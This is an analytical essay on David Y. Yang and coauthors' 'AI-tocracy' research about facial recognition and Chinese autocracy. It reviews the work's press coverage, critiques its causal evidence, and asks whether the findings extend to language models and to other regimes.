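# David Y. Yang's Research on AI and Autocracy: Public Reception, Policy Use and Criticism

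## What the research claims and how it reached the public

David Y. Yang is a professor of economics at Harvard University and directs its Center for History and Economics. Since 2020 he has published a series of papers on artificial intelligence and the Chinese state with Martin Beraja of MIT and Noam Yuchtman, who was at the London School of Economics when the main papers came out. Andrew Kao, then a doctoral student at Harvard, joined them for the best known, *AI-tocracy* (2023). The papers deal mainly with facial-recognition AI, which identifies people from images or video. The researchers wanted to know whether this technology helps an autocratic government keep control, and whether the government's purchases in turn improve the technology.

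### An exception to an old rule

Many economists expected autocracy and innovation to undermine each other. People have little reason to found a company if a ruler can seize it once it succeeds. Growth is also risky for the ruler, because it creates rivals and a richer public that may ask for rights. Yuchtman called this view a "reassuring equilibrium" in July 2022 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank (transcript in *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, 2022). It was reassuring to Western democracies because it implied that they would stay ahead technologically and that autocracies hoping to catch up would have to liberalise. Beraja and colleagues name two exceptions, Soviet aerospace and the chemical engineering of imperial Germany.

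They argue that AI could be another, for two reasons. AI is a technology for making predictions, which is useful to a government that wants to know who its opponents are and what they will do next. It also needs large amounts of data, which such a government collects anyway.

The loop they propose begins with unrest. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world, and matched each to its prefecture (the administrative level below the province). They then searched almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those awarded to any of 7,837 facial-recognition firms. About 28,000 of these were public security contracts, placed by police or another agency responsible for domestic security. In one, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered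 a system in August 2018 that should cover at least 30 million people. In the quarter after an episode of unrest, police in the same prefecture buy more facial recognition than they otherwise would. They also buy more high-resolution cameras. Departments that have bought the software later hire fewer officers and assign a larger share of new hires to desk jobs.

"AI-tocracy" then examines whether facial recognition reduces later unrest. Police buy the software where unrest already exists, so a plain comparison of well-equipped and poorly equipped prefectures would mislead. The paper therefore uses weather that tends to bring people onto the streets, and finds that such weather produces less unrest where police have already built up a larger stock of facial recognition.

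The contracts also give firms money and access to police video that they could hardly obtain any other way. An algorithm trained to follow a face from one street camera to the next can also recognize a returning customer in a shop. Yang and his coauthors call a public security contract "politically motivated" if it was issued after a quarter of above-median local unrest, so they infer the motive rather than observe it. Within two years of their first such contract, firms produced about 49% more software, for commercial buyers as well as for government.

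Better software then strengthens the police, who buy more of it, and so on. The authors call this situation "AI-tocracy", in which AI strengthens an autocratic regime and the regime's demand for AI stimulates more innovation. However, they infer that the newer software strengthens the police. They count contracts, unrest events and software releases, but do not measure whether the software a firm writes after its contract makes police any better at preventing later protests.

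### How police data could reach commercial products

The part of the loop that runs through data has a paper of its own. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, start from a small model of a firm that writes software for two kinds of customer. Leaving out the characteristics of the firm and of the contract, it is

$$q_c = F_c(d_g, d_p, s, n_c), \qquad q_g = F_g(d_g, d_p, s, n_g)$$

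where $q_c$ is commercial software and $q_g$ is government software. Government data $d_g$ and private data $d_p$ appear in both equations, because using data (or an algorithm trained on it) for one product does not use it up for another. The same goes for $s$, which covers things like tools for managing large datasets. Engineers are different: someone working for the police ($n_g$) is not working for the shops ($n_c$). A police contract could therefore raise a firm's commercial output or lower it, depending on whether the shared data outweighs the diverted staff.

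To find out which, the researchers needed to know how much data each contract gave the firm. No record shows this, so they used surveillance cameras as a stand-in. They classed a contract as "data-rich" if the prefecture had an above-median number of cameras per resident when the contract was awarded, and as "data-scarce" otherwise. Of the 919 firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency, 387 had a data-rich one. The researchers measured how each firm's software releases changed after the contract, then compared the change between the two groups. Since both groups had won police contracts, the benefits common to all such contracts (money, reputation, connections) should largely cancel out.

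Data-rich contracts led to about one more commercial product than data-scarce ones after a year and 1.9 more after three years, an increase of 20.2% over the pre-contract level. Government software also rose by 2.9 products, so the commercial gain did not come at the expense of software for the police.

The result calls for some caution because camera density is only a proxy for the data a firm could see, and the firms with data-rich contracts were older, better capitalised and already more productive. However, the two groups were on similar paths before their contracts, and Beraja and colleagues found that controlling for firms' earlier size and output barely changed the result. The estimate seems fairly persuasive on the narrow question of whether more government data helps a Chinese firm that already has a police contract. It includes no firms from democracies and does not address unrest,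 and both limits matter when judging the press coverage.

### From working paper to headline

The data study circulated as a working paper from August 2020 and "AI-tocracy" from November 2021. Yang and his co-authors helped popularise the work themselves with a December 2021 column for the economics site VoxEU, "Autocratic AI Dystopias: From Science Fiction to Social Science Fact", a title much bolder than anything in the journal articles. Harvard Magazine covered the research in spring 2022, and CSIS held an event on it that July with Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI). SCCEI also condensed the unrest study into a six-minute brief for policy readers. The Harvard Gazette reported on a talk by Yang in March 2023, the month the finished article went online. MIT News covered the article in July, and the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in August.

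Most of this attention came from universities with ties to the researchers. Harvard and MIT employ three of the paper's four authors, and Yang took his doctorate at Stanford. The university outlets also tended to feature their own researchers. The Harvard pieces name only Yang, while MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* introduces "a new study co-led by an MIT professor" and quotes Beraja. None of the Harvard, MIT or Spectrum pieces includes a critic. The only outside scholar is Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto, who calls the paper "excellent and important" in MIT News. Goldfarb is well placed to judge it, but he also co-wrote the work from which the paper takes its description of AI as a technology of prediction.

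Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) wrote about their research in a July 2024 Taipei Times commentary on Chinese exports of the technology.

### What the coverage kept and what it lost

The boldest phrase comes from Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage*, where the journalist Daniel Oberhaus wrote that authoritarian governments such as China's "may have an inherent and decisive advantage" over democracies in developing new facial-recognition technology. He was describing the data study, which compared Chinese firms with other Chinese firms and found two extra commercial products over three years. That is weak support for "inherent and decisive", even though he wrote "may" and limited the claim to facial recognition. The authors write of "a contribution of government data" to the rise of these firms, and they point out that Chinese AI companies also receive a range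 of subsidies.

"Inherent" also fits badly with what Yang told the magazine. He suggested that Western countries might treat access to government data as public infrastructure, like roads or bridges, while keeping basic privacy protections. If that would work, the advantage belongs to states that share data with firms, which a democracy could choose to do. Oberhaus went further still when he wrote that facial-recognition companies had languished in the United States and Europe because of policymakers' one-sided attention to privacy, a claim the study did not test.

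There is a smaller slip over timing. Harvard Magazine has firms with data-rich contracts pulling ahead "almost immediately". In the published table, the gap in commercial software first becomes statistically distinguishable from zero about a year after the contract. (Oberhaus had the working paper, whose numbers may have differed.)

Press accounts of the findings on unrest were most likely to lose the qualification that the method was indirect. In the 2023 article, Yang and his co-authors write that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the purchases on later unrest, so they use the weather instead. MIT News quoted those words and explained the weather test, and its account is the most careful in the press on this point. Laursen's Spectrum piece, *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, reported that buying more of the technology "predicts less future unrest",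 which is the direct relationship that Yang and his co-authors had declined to estimate. Laursen's explanation was that people stayed at home because police could identify them. That is plausible, but the 2023 article offers only anecdotal evidence on how the software works against protest, and it mentions deterrence as just one possibility.

The policy briefs were blunter. SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation* states that the purchases "suppressed unrest in their locality". In her feature accompanying the CSIS event, Ilaria Mazzocco wrote that the authors used statistical analysis "to prove" that places with the technology were less likely to see unrest later. The article's abstract also states without qualification that procurement "indeed suppresses subsequent unrest".

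Mazzocco's feature also contains two numerical discrepancies. She reported the gain of two commercial and three government products as relative to companies with no government contract, but the research compares data-rich contracts with data-scarce ones. She also reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in police AI (a standard deviation measures how widely a quantity varies) halved the effect of good weather on unrest. In the 2023 article, the reduction is a quarter, and the figure of a half applies to AI and cameras bought together. She used the 2021 version, so the second discrepancy may reflect a later revision.

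Some public accounts of the research kept its limit to facial recognition more clearly than others. Mazzocco repeated it ("at least in this field") and noted that Chinese algorithms ranked lower in other areas such as language. The limit is largely missing from Harvard Gazette's *Why China has edge on AI*, which mentions a ranking of facial-recognition companies but discusses "AI" throughout. Yang also spoke more broadly himself, saying at the talk that autocratic governments would like to predict "the whereabouts, thoughts, and behaviors of citizens" and that AI is fundamentally a technology for prediction. This is a reasonable account of what such governments want, but the evidence behind it concerns facial-recognition software.

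In footnote 10 of the 2023 article, Yang and his coauthors write that AI supplies "a component of China's coercive capacity" and that repression contributes in part to China's rise in AI. They deny that their findings show that China's political stability rests primarily on AI (adding "yet" in parentheses), and they deny that China's AI innovation is rooted primarily in repression. This is probably the most important qualification in the article for a general reader, because without it the loop between AI and repression sounds like an explanation of the whole regime and the whole industry.

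Neither MIT News nor Spectrum passed on this caution. MIT News presented the abstract's line that "AI innovation entrenches the regime" as following from the findings, but cut the words just before it, that the results "suggest the possibility" of sustained innovation under the regime. The subheading of Laursen's Spectrum article described local police use of facial recognition as "driving an AI tech rush", which is hard to reconcile with "in part". Laursen did include a related warning from Yuchtman that autocracy can harm innovation in other ways, for example by driving away inventive people and foreign investors, and that spending on tools of repression may crowd out other technologies. Beraja similarly told MIT News that the study does not contradict earlier evidence that democratic institutions generate more growth over time.

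Mazzocco's CSIS feature, published before the final article, came closest to making the point in footnote 10. She wrote that Chinese public security agencies were good at tracking dissidents long before they had AI, and she credited the rise of Chinese AI to entrepreneurs, international collaboration and state investment, with surveillance data as one factor among several. She had room for this in a long feature for specialists. The paper's strongest sentence is in the abstract and its main qualification is in a footnote, so a reporter working from the abstract and an interview would have had to look for the qualification.

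Academic papers were still citing the research in 2026, some of them on subjects that have little to do with autocracy. Those that cite *Data-intensive innovation and the State* include studies of whether surveillance cameras reduce crime and of cloud computing and factory pollution in China.

The public argument had spread well beyond facial recognition. Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, argued that "open societies are at a disadvantage". *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, presents AI as a crucial tool of repression that also helps activists to organise. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, dispute that AI is a "silver bullet" for autocrats. They accept that it can confirm a suspect's identity, but think it far less reliable at picking out dangerous people from among millions of ordinary citizens. Much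 of what Chinese police bought in the AI-tocracy data probably confirms identities, while Yang's line about predicting citizens' thoughts is about finding dangerous people.

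## Whether the evidence shows cause and effect

The evidence for the three links of the loop in "AI-tocracy" varies in strength. The evidence that unrest leads police to buy facial recognition is fairly good. The evidence that these purchases reduce unrest is weaker, although most claims about AI and repression depend on it. Firms clearly release more software after winning police contracts, but it is less clear how much of this is innovation and how much has to do with politics.

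### Counting unrest in a censored press

All three results depend on the 9,267 unrest events from GDELT, and an objection is that Chinese censors influence the news reports these events are drawn from. If police departments that buy surveillance software also got better at keeping protests out of the press, recorded unrest would fall even if the number of protests stayed the same.

Beraja and colleagues respond by citing research finding that Chinese censors generally leave reports of local unrest alone, and an argument that the central government benefits from such reports because they show how local officials are performing. They also compared their counts with other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, and found very similar levels. Finally, they analyzed protests, demands and threats separately. Censorship should distort these to different degrees because they differ in political sensitivity,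 so similar results for all three would suggest that censorship is not driving the findings.

Göbel and Steinhardt, in *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy* (2022), are much less optimistic about news data. They hand-coded 3,107 protests in Guangzhou, Shanghai and Chongqing between January 2014 and May 2016. Social media posts covered 93% of them, international news outlets 3% (English-language outlets under 1%) and domestic outlets 1.3%. The odds of international coverage were about 14 times as high for protests with at least 500 participants as for smaller ones. Domestic outlets covered none of the protests against the regime.

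Their study does not test GDELT, which draws on more than 100 sources for China and may do better. But Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues, who extracted data on protests in six European countries from GDELT for *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, argue that its size gives it an unjustified appearance of validity.

Beraja and colleagues compare each prefecture with itself over time, so if the local press always misses most protests, the undercount does relatively little harm beyond adding noise. The estimates are biased if press coverage changes along with purchases, which is harder to check.

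Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The summary table lists an average of 2.4 unrest events per prefecture per quarter over 8,167 observations, or about 19,800 events in total. This is more than twice the 9,267 in the text. The same arithmetic gives about 18,700 contracts with agencies other than the police, compared with 6,557 in the text. There may be a simple explanation, such as a different counting rule, but the article does not give one.

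### From unrest to purchases

A prefecture with one standard deviation more unrest in a quarter buys 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Based on the summary table, this means that about 18 more events are followed by about 0.7 more police contracts. Controlling for local GDP, population, government revenue and earlier AI purchases barely changes the estimate. Purchases are only slightly higher before the unrest, rise sharply in the quarter after it and then decline, which looks like a response rather than a long-planned expansion. The matching purchases of cameras suggest that the police intend to use the software.

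Something else, such as a local economic shock, could still cause both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore use weather as an instrumental variable, a source of variation that should affect purchases only through unrest. A thunderstorm can affect whether a protest happens on a given day, but it gives police no obvious reason to order software. If purchases rise after unrest that the weather helped bring about, the unrest probably caused the rise.

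Beraja and colleagues built the instrument from 18 weather variables, which they combined with one another and with an indicator for whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China that day. They then used LASSO, a statistical method that discards weak predictors, to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The combination selected most often was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere, which predicts more local unrest. They suggest that extreme weather may cause hardship and anger at the government's response, or make it harder to send out police. In Göbel and Steinhardt's social media data, rain is associated with fewer protests, while in their news data it has no detectable effect.

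With this instrument the estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.38.

The authors report that weather alone does not strongly predict local unrest, and that LASSO finds no weather variable that predicts police purchases. The second result is reassuring, because a storm that affected police budgets directly should have shown up there. Together, however, the results mean that the instrument gets most of its strength from the national pattern of unrest. "Thunder" and "thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere" differ only on days when the rest of the country was quiet, and the authors do not report how many such days there were. Their model removes anything that affects all prefectures equally in a quarter. A tense period that raised both unrest and police spending in some prefectures more than others could still bias the estimate, but only if it also coincided with local storms, which seems unlikely.

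Critics of weather instruments in general argue that weather affects too many things. In *Rain, rain, go away* (2025), Mellon reviewed 289 studies and identified 194 potential ways for weather to affect an outcome other than through the variable being studied. (An early version, the subject of the blog post *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), had 137.) If rain affects both income and voting, for example, a researcher who uses it to isolate changes in income can't assume that it affects the outcome only through income. According to a summary by Poliscidata, a political science data site, Mellon finds that plausible other effects of weather are often large enough to overturn published results.

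The most plausible other way weather could affect purchases here is through the local economy, since storm damage can change what police can spend. But controlling for GDP and government revenue barely changes the estimate, and weather alone does not predict purchases. Mellon's objection is therefore probably weaker here than for a study that uses rainfall alone.

Still, the figure of 0.38 is probably too high. The procedure splits the data at random into ten parts. A number called the seed determines the split, which affects the result. Beraja and colleagues used seed 1 throughout. When they tried the first 100 seeds, the median estimate was 0.24, and seed 1 gave a larger effect than about 87 of them. They disclose this in a footnote and an appendix figure. The median is close to the plain estimate of 0.20, so the check supports the direction of the effect but removes most of the apparent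 increase. Other versions of the instrument give estimates between about 0.20 and 0.40, all positive and statistically significant. It seems likely that unrest causes police to buy facial recognition, with an effect nearer 0.2 than 0.4.

### From purchases to less unrest

For the weather test of whether the software works, Beraja and colleagues estimate

$$U_{it} = \beta_1 A_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 W_{it} + \beta_3 (W_{it} \times A_{i,t-1}) + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \delta_t X_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

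where $U_{it}$ is unrest in prefecture $i$ in quarter $t$, $A_{i,t-1}$ is the stock of police AI up to the previous quarter, and $W_{it}$ is "conducive weather", the amount of unrest that the LASSO model predicts. The terms $\alpha_t$ and $\gamma_i$ absorb whatever is common to a quarter or permanent in a prefecture, $\delta_t X_i$ covers local characteristics such as GDP, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remainder. The coefficient that matters is $\beta_3$. If it is negative, AI weakens the effect of the weather.

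In the version that controls for GDP, $\beta_2$ is 0.918 and $\beta_3$ is −0.227. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, weather one standard deviation more conducive to unrest is associated with 0.918 standard deviations more unrest, or roughly 17 extra events in the units of the summary table. Where the stock is one standard deviation higher, the same weather is associated with 0.918 − 0.227 = 0.691 standard deviations more unrest, or roughly 13 extra events, which is about a quarter less.

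The remaining coefficient, $\beta_1$, receives less attention. It is −0.008, which means that in average weather a larger stock of AI makes almost no difference to unrest. The abstract's claim of suppression therefore really applies to periods when conditions favour unrest. (Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so $\beta_1$ may hide a larger reduction.)

The main objection is that the stock of AI is not close to random, even though the weather may be. Prefectures with a lot of police AI could differ in other ways that make unrest less sensitive to storms, such as better drainage, more officers or tighter control of the press. The controls for GDP, population and revenue do not fully deal with this, because they allow richer prefectures to have more or less unrest in each quarter but do not allow wealth to change how strongly unrest responds to the weather, which is what $\beta_3$ measures.

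Beraja and colleagues test several of these alternatives. Neither past unrest nor local leaders' chances of promotion change the response to weather. The estimate for AI stays at −0.27 when they also let the response vary with past police hiring. Their most important test replaces police AI with AI bought by public bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools. If modern, well-run places simply had less weather-driven unrest, this AI should also appear to reduce it. Its coefficient is −0.044, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

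This is a good test, but the result is less decisive than it looks. Two estimates do not necessarily differ significantly just because one is significant and the other is not. The gap between −0.227 and −0.044 is 0.18, and the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the estimates, are 0.115 and 0.030. If the two estimates are independent, the gap is about 1.5 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold of about 2. This calculation uses the published figures but is not in the article, and the estimates are unlikely to be fully independent because they come from the same prefectures. Putting both kinds of AI into one regression would settle the matter better, but the authors do not report one.

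The main estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval running from almost no reduction in the weather's effect to a reduction of about half. The true uncertainty could be larger, because neighbouring places share their weather. A study of rainfall and US elections, summarised in Poliscidata's *Historical Weather Reveals Bigger Uncertainty in Rainfall’s Effect on Turnout*, argues that conventional standard errors can understate uncertainty for this reason. Beraja and colleagues have 260 weather stations for 344 prefectures, so some prefectures have identical weather data, but their standard errors treat prefectures as independent.

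The authors describe the results for three types of unrest (protests, demands and threats) as qualitatively similar. All three coefficients are negative, but in the version that includes GDP they are −0.18, −0.06 and −0.33, and those for demands and threats are not significant. This weakens the reply to the censorship objection, which depends on the three results being similar.

The results for cameras fit a causal interpretation better. Cameras alone have no detectable effect on how strongly unrest responds to weather, while AI and cameras together reduce that response by more than half. This is what one would expect if the software causes the reduction and needs good video to do so. However, prefectures with more AI and cameras have significantly more unrest in average weather, which is awkward for this explanation.

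The results are consistent with facial recognition suppressing unrest, and the paper's tests rule out some simpler alternative explanations. But the evidence is suggestive at best, and readers who already doubted that the software had much effect could reasonably still doubt it.

### From contracts to new software

For the innovation results, Beraja and colleagues use a more familiar design, comparing each firm's software releases before and after its first politically motivated contract, relative to firms without such a contract. Two years after the contract, the contracted firms have released about 10.7 more products, of which 5.1 are commercial and 3.5 are for government. This is a 49% increase over the 22 products that the average firm had released beforehand. The gain stays between 10 and 13 products when the researchers drop contracts from Xinjiang, allow contracts from Beijing and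 Shanghai to have different effects, or keep only firms from outside the contracting province.

Police might simply choose firms that are about to grow. The authors find no sign that the chosen firms were already growing faster, but concede that they "cannot absolutely rule out some role for differential selection".

Any government contract in the same place might also have had the same effect. To check, the authors compare police contracts with other agencies' contracts, all awarded after quarters of high unrest. Firms with police contracts release 9.8 more products than the others. When they control for the firm's earlier size and the value of the contract, the gap falls to 4.0, with a standard error of 3.8, and is no longer statistically significant. For commercial software, the gap falls from 5.5 to 2.0 and is also insignificant.

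The authors call this control "arguably overcontrolling", because money is one way a contract helps a firm. That is a fair objection to controlling for the contract's value, but not to controlling for a firm's earlier size, which is not a result of the contract. Larger firms may both win police work and release more software. The authors combine size and value in a single index, so readers cannot tell which one closes the gap. When they use the weather to predict which quarters had high unrest, the gap with the same controls is 4.1 products and statistically significant. Police contracts therefore probably still have some advantage, but it may be less than half of the headline difference.

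None of this isolates the role of politics. That requires comparing police contracts awarded after unrest with those awarded after calm quarters. The authors find that contracts awarded after unrest lead to no less commercial software, and perhaps somewhat more. They reasonably present this as evidence that political motives do not distort innovation, but it also suggests that much of the gain comes from police contracts of any kind. The article's statement that innovation is "spurred directly by the application of political repression itself" is stronger than this comparison supports.

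In the section on spillovers, facial-recognition firms that never won a contract, but have their headquarters in a place with unrest, release 24 more products in the two years after the unrest. That is more than twice the effect of winning a contract. The authors read this result as suggestive of positive spillovers, but a simpler explanation is that unrest is more common in fast-growing cities where AI firms are also doing well. They raise this possibility for contracted firms and reasonably reply that those firms usually come from elsewhere, and that the result holds when unrest is predicted from the weather. This reply does not cover the spillover estimate, so the estimate is weak evidence that the whole industry gains.

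More software may not mean more innovation. The counts come from a government register in which Chinese firms must list new products and major upgrades. They seem fairly complete, since all 103 releases in the share prospectus of Megvii, a large facial-recognition company, appear in the data. Firms with more releases also have higher market values. But counting releases gives a small tool the same weight as a major system, and Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that the products are generally "micro-inventions rather than macro-inventions".

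"AI-tocracy" tries to address quality by looking only at video-based facial recognition, which it treats as the most difficult part of the field. The gain there is about 1.2 products and is not statistically significant in the basic version. It is significant when the paper uses weather to predict unrest, but the gain in commercial products is not significant in either version. The paper also treats exports as a sign of quality.

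The split between commercial and government software is less certain than the total. A machine-learning model sorted the products after training on 13,000 that people had labelled, and its median accuracy in identifying the type of customer was 72%. When the authors changed the model's settings, the estimated commercial gain stayed between 5 and 6 products, but its standard error roughly doubled and it was no longer statistically significant in any of the three variants of the basic version. The authors describe the results as robust to these changes, which is true of the estimate's size but not its precision.

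### Replication and outside checks

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2023 article or a formal comment on it. Göbel and Steinhardt, and also Mellon, criticise kinds of data and method that the article uses, but they do not re-run its analysis. The article's data are in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so outside researchers could put police and non-police AI into one regression, or separate firm size from contract value.

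Checking the unrest counts against better records would be harder. Freedom House, a US organisation that monitors political rights, runs the China Dissent Monitor, whose staff try to record protest posts before censors delete them, which can happen within minutes. The Strategist's *The last public database tracking protests in China* (2025) reported that, as of July 2025, the only remaining public source of this kind was about to shut down.

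## Whether the findings apply beyond facial recognition in China

Even if the weather test is right and facial recognition does reduce unrest when conditions favour protest, public arguments about AI and autocracy usually depend on further assumptions. Some assume that fewer local protests make the whole regime safer, others that other kinds of AI work the same way or that other autocracies can repeat what China has done. The claim that AI entrenches dictatorship depends on all three assumptions.

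### From local protests to the survival of the regime

Beraja and colleagues write that the Chinese case "suggests a stable equilibrium" of continued innovation and more entrenched autocracy. The best argument for this starts with the claim that a small protest may never become a large one if police can identify its organisers. Yang (2024), in *China: Autocracy 2.0*, a survey of research on China's political economy, adds that local officials have good reason to use whatever tools they have, because the central government blocks their promotion if protests exceed a certain level. He also argues that a government that relies on facial recognition has little reason to seize the companies that make it, so investors can keep putting money in.

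The data are not enough to tell whether surveillance helps a regime survive, because they end in 2020 and the Communist Party faced no nationwide challenge on the mainland in the years they cover. The nearest thing to one came in November 2022, when people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against covid lockdowns. Surveillance did not prevent these protests, and Beijing eased most of the restrictions within weeks, although the authorities also detained some participants.

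Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College and the author of *The Sentinel State*, a 2024 book on Chinese surveillance, said in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024) that only regime insiders, not street protesters, pose a plausible threat to Xi Jinping. Facial recognition bought by a prefecture's police seems unlikely to help much against insiders. Pei attributes the party's record since 1989 partly to surveillance and partly to a booming economy that produced fewer enemies. He estimates from local yearbooks that the authorities keep between 7.3 and 12.7 million people on watch lists, slightly under 1% of the population, and thinks that a slump which added another 1% could overwhelm the system. He did not measure that threshold, and the 2023 paper's estimates can't be used to test it because they come mostly from years of steady growth.

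In his survey, Yang explains that the Chinese government has tolerated thousands of street protests a year partly because they show it where people are unhappy, so it can respond before the anger grows. If so, software that keeps people at home also deprives the government of this information, and a fall in unrest may mean less warning as well as more control. Yang argues that technology lets the regime have more information and more control. This is plausible for social media, where censors can read a post before they hide it, but less so for facial recognition, which can identify protesters but not their grievances.

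"AI-tocracy" qualifies the phrase "stable equilibrium" in a footnote, which says that the outcome is "not inevitable" because the usual problems of autocracy, such as the risk that the state will seize a successful company, could outweigh the benefits of the loop. Yang's survey suggests that these problems are growing. Since 2019 the government has imposed sudden restrictions on digital payments, gaming, private tutoring and ride-hailing, and the party has extended its influence inside companies. Yang expects this to discourage investment but not to weaken the regime's grip. China could therefore end up with the entrenched autocracy that "AI-tocracy" describes but without the innovation.

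### From facial recognition to other AI

The two reasons Yang and his co-authors give for thinking AI suits autocracy are not specific to facial recognition, since other kinds of AI also make predictions and need data. Yang extends the argument to large language models (the technology behind chatbots), writing that political use has not yet slowed their progress in China and may have stimulated it. A representative of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, quoted in The New York Times' *China's security state sells an AI dream*, said that police reports were especially valuable to the company because "the data volume is extremely large". By this account, police data helps improve speech recognition as it does facial recognition, though the claim comes from the head of the department that sells to the police.

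The route is probably narrower for language models than for facial recognition, because much of the text they learn from is on the open internet, unlike police video. Yang's evidence is also thin. He acknowledges that Chinese social media may contain too little about sensitive topics, but says Chinese-language posts on Facebook and X partly fill the gap. He cites an unpublished paper by Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University who is not one of his co-authors and who has mostly emphasized the limits of AI for autocrats.

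A larger gap is that the research doesn't show whether the gains in facial recognition came at the expense of other AI or of other fields. Beraja and colleagues looked only at facial-recognition firms and concede that they are "unable to investigate" this. If police contracts drew engineers away from medicine or chip design, China could have become less innovative overall and the published results would look the same. On the other hand, Yuchtman told Laursen that police video might improve related technologies such as machine vision for self-driving cars, but he called the extent of such spillovers an open question for engineers.

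### Language models in censorship and policing

Chinese authorities have adopted language models quickly. *Research Report on Governance Modernization* (2023), from the state-run think tank CAICT, lists more than 50 large models that provincial and local governments had deployed. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the Chinese Communist Party using language models and other AI to automate censorship and suppress dissent before it develops.

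The most concrete account of policing comes from the Financial Times, which reviewed more than a dozen procurement documents. According to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, which summarises that investigation, local authorities are adding vision and language models to old camera networks. The new systems raise an alert when a crowd forms, and officers can search footage by typing a description such as a woman wearing a red hat. Vanderbilt University's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) cites internal documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese surveillance company. It reports that the company's research teams were exploring how language models could make sense of huge volumes of intercepted data, including people's location histories.

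These purchases and plans are good evidence that the state wants language models for repression. But nobody appears to have tested whether the models reduce unrest, even with a method as indirect as the weather test.

AI censorship models may fail when the regime needs them most. Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California San Diego, explained Eddie Yang's argument for this in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* A model learns to recognise sensitive posts from examples. If people censor themselves, or censors have already removed the posts, the model has few examples to learn from. This matters little in quiet times, but in a crisis people suddenly write things that were not in the examples, and the model lets them through.

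Cameron Berg went much further in a 2026 Wall Street Journal essay, "AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism". In the passages that appear in Genetic Literacy Project's *Digital freedom* (2026), Berg argues that China's internet controls worked because censors could block websites and filter searches, but that chatbot conversations are private and can't be controlled at a similar point. He adds that even censored Chinese chatbots have been hard to keep within the party's limits, and that American models "deployed inside China" would be even more subversive.

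The weak point is that the company running a chatbot can see conversations that the neighbours can't. Pan told Truex that she had asked DeepSeek, a Chinese model, about visiting a section of the Great Wall, and that the whole conversation vanished when Mao Zedong came up. The advocacy group Human Rights in China reports in its *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, avoided questions about Xi Jinping and about 4 June 1989. The Chinese government can block American models, and Roberts expects most people to use whatever is easily available. She also recalled that people had made the same hopeful prediction about social media, which activists then used to organise and governments used to repress.

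Pan offered one good argument for Berg's side. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with the skill can retrain a copy to remove the political restrictions. That will help some activists and researchers, but it seems unlikely to subvert communism, and saying it is "bound to" do so is far too strong.

### From China to other autocracies

The authors' first example is Russia. They note that it already uses facial recognition for political control, and that Chinese and Russian firms held five of the top ten places in a US government accuracy ranking. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) summarises a study of six AI systems by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, which includes an example from Moscow, where metro passengers can pay with their faces. Police have used the payment system to find people who took part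 in earlier anti-government protests and arrest them before the next one.

The historical parallels that Beraja and colleagues draw are less helpful. Soviet aerospace and the chemical engineering of imperial Germany show that an autocracy can lead in a technology it values. But imperial Germany fell in 1918 and the Soviet Union in 1991, so neither is strong evidence that such technology entrenches autocracies. Their other parallels, DARPA (the US military research agency behind the early internet), Israel's military-backed technology sector and French nuclear engineering, all come from democracies. These support the idea that a state can speed up the development of a technology it needs, but they also suggest that the state need not be an autocracy. Beraja and colleagues accept this, and say only that the effect may matter more in autocracies because these otherwise treat innovators badly.

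Pei doubts that other regimes can copy the Chinese system, because equipment is only part of it. The party has members in workplaces, villages and neighbourhoods, and it recruits people to watch others by offering or withholding jobs and favours. Countries that buy Chinese technology will become better at surveillance, he says, but "they cannot import the CCP". Iran's experience fits this. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government installed AI street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but women kept defying it. When millions joined protests in January 2026, the regime survived by killing people on a huge scale. The cameras were not enough to prevent the protests, though they may have had some effect, since nobody knows how many people would have protested without them.

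Language models may spread to other countries more easily than an informant network. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* cites research on a local-language chatbot in Uganda built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The chatbot repeats Beijing's preferred account of China and softens criticism of Uganda's government. However, this is only one chatbot, and it may not have changed anyone's mind.

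In the 2023 article, the authors say only that the loop "may become relevant in other contexts" and call for more research. They have since done some of that research, on imports of Chinese systems. Yuchtman told Laursen that the effects of other forms of AI outside China's prefectures were a matter for future work.

### Whether AI repression is a new kind of repression

The 2023 article sorts repressive technology into stages, and Yang uses the same labels in his 2024 survey, with different meanings.

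| Stage | Beraja and colleagues | Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy 1.0 | The threat of brute force, which people obey out of fear | Fear and coercion, with rulers and citizens both short of information, as in China before the late 1970s |
| Autocracy 2.0 | Propaganda and censorship, which work by persuasion | Economic opportunity, limited tolerance of protest, managed information and advanced technology, including facial recognition |
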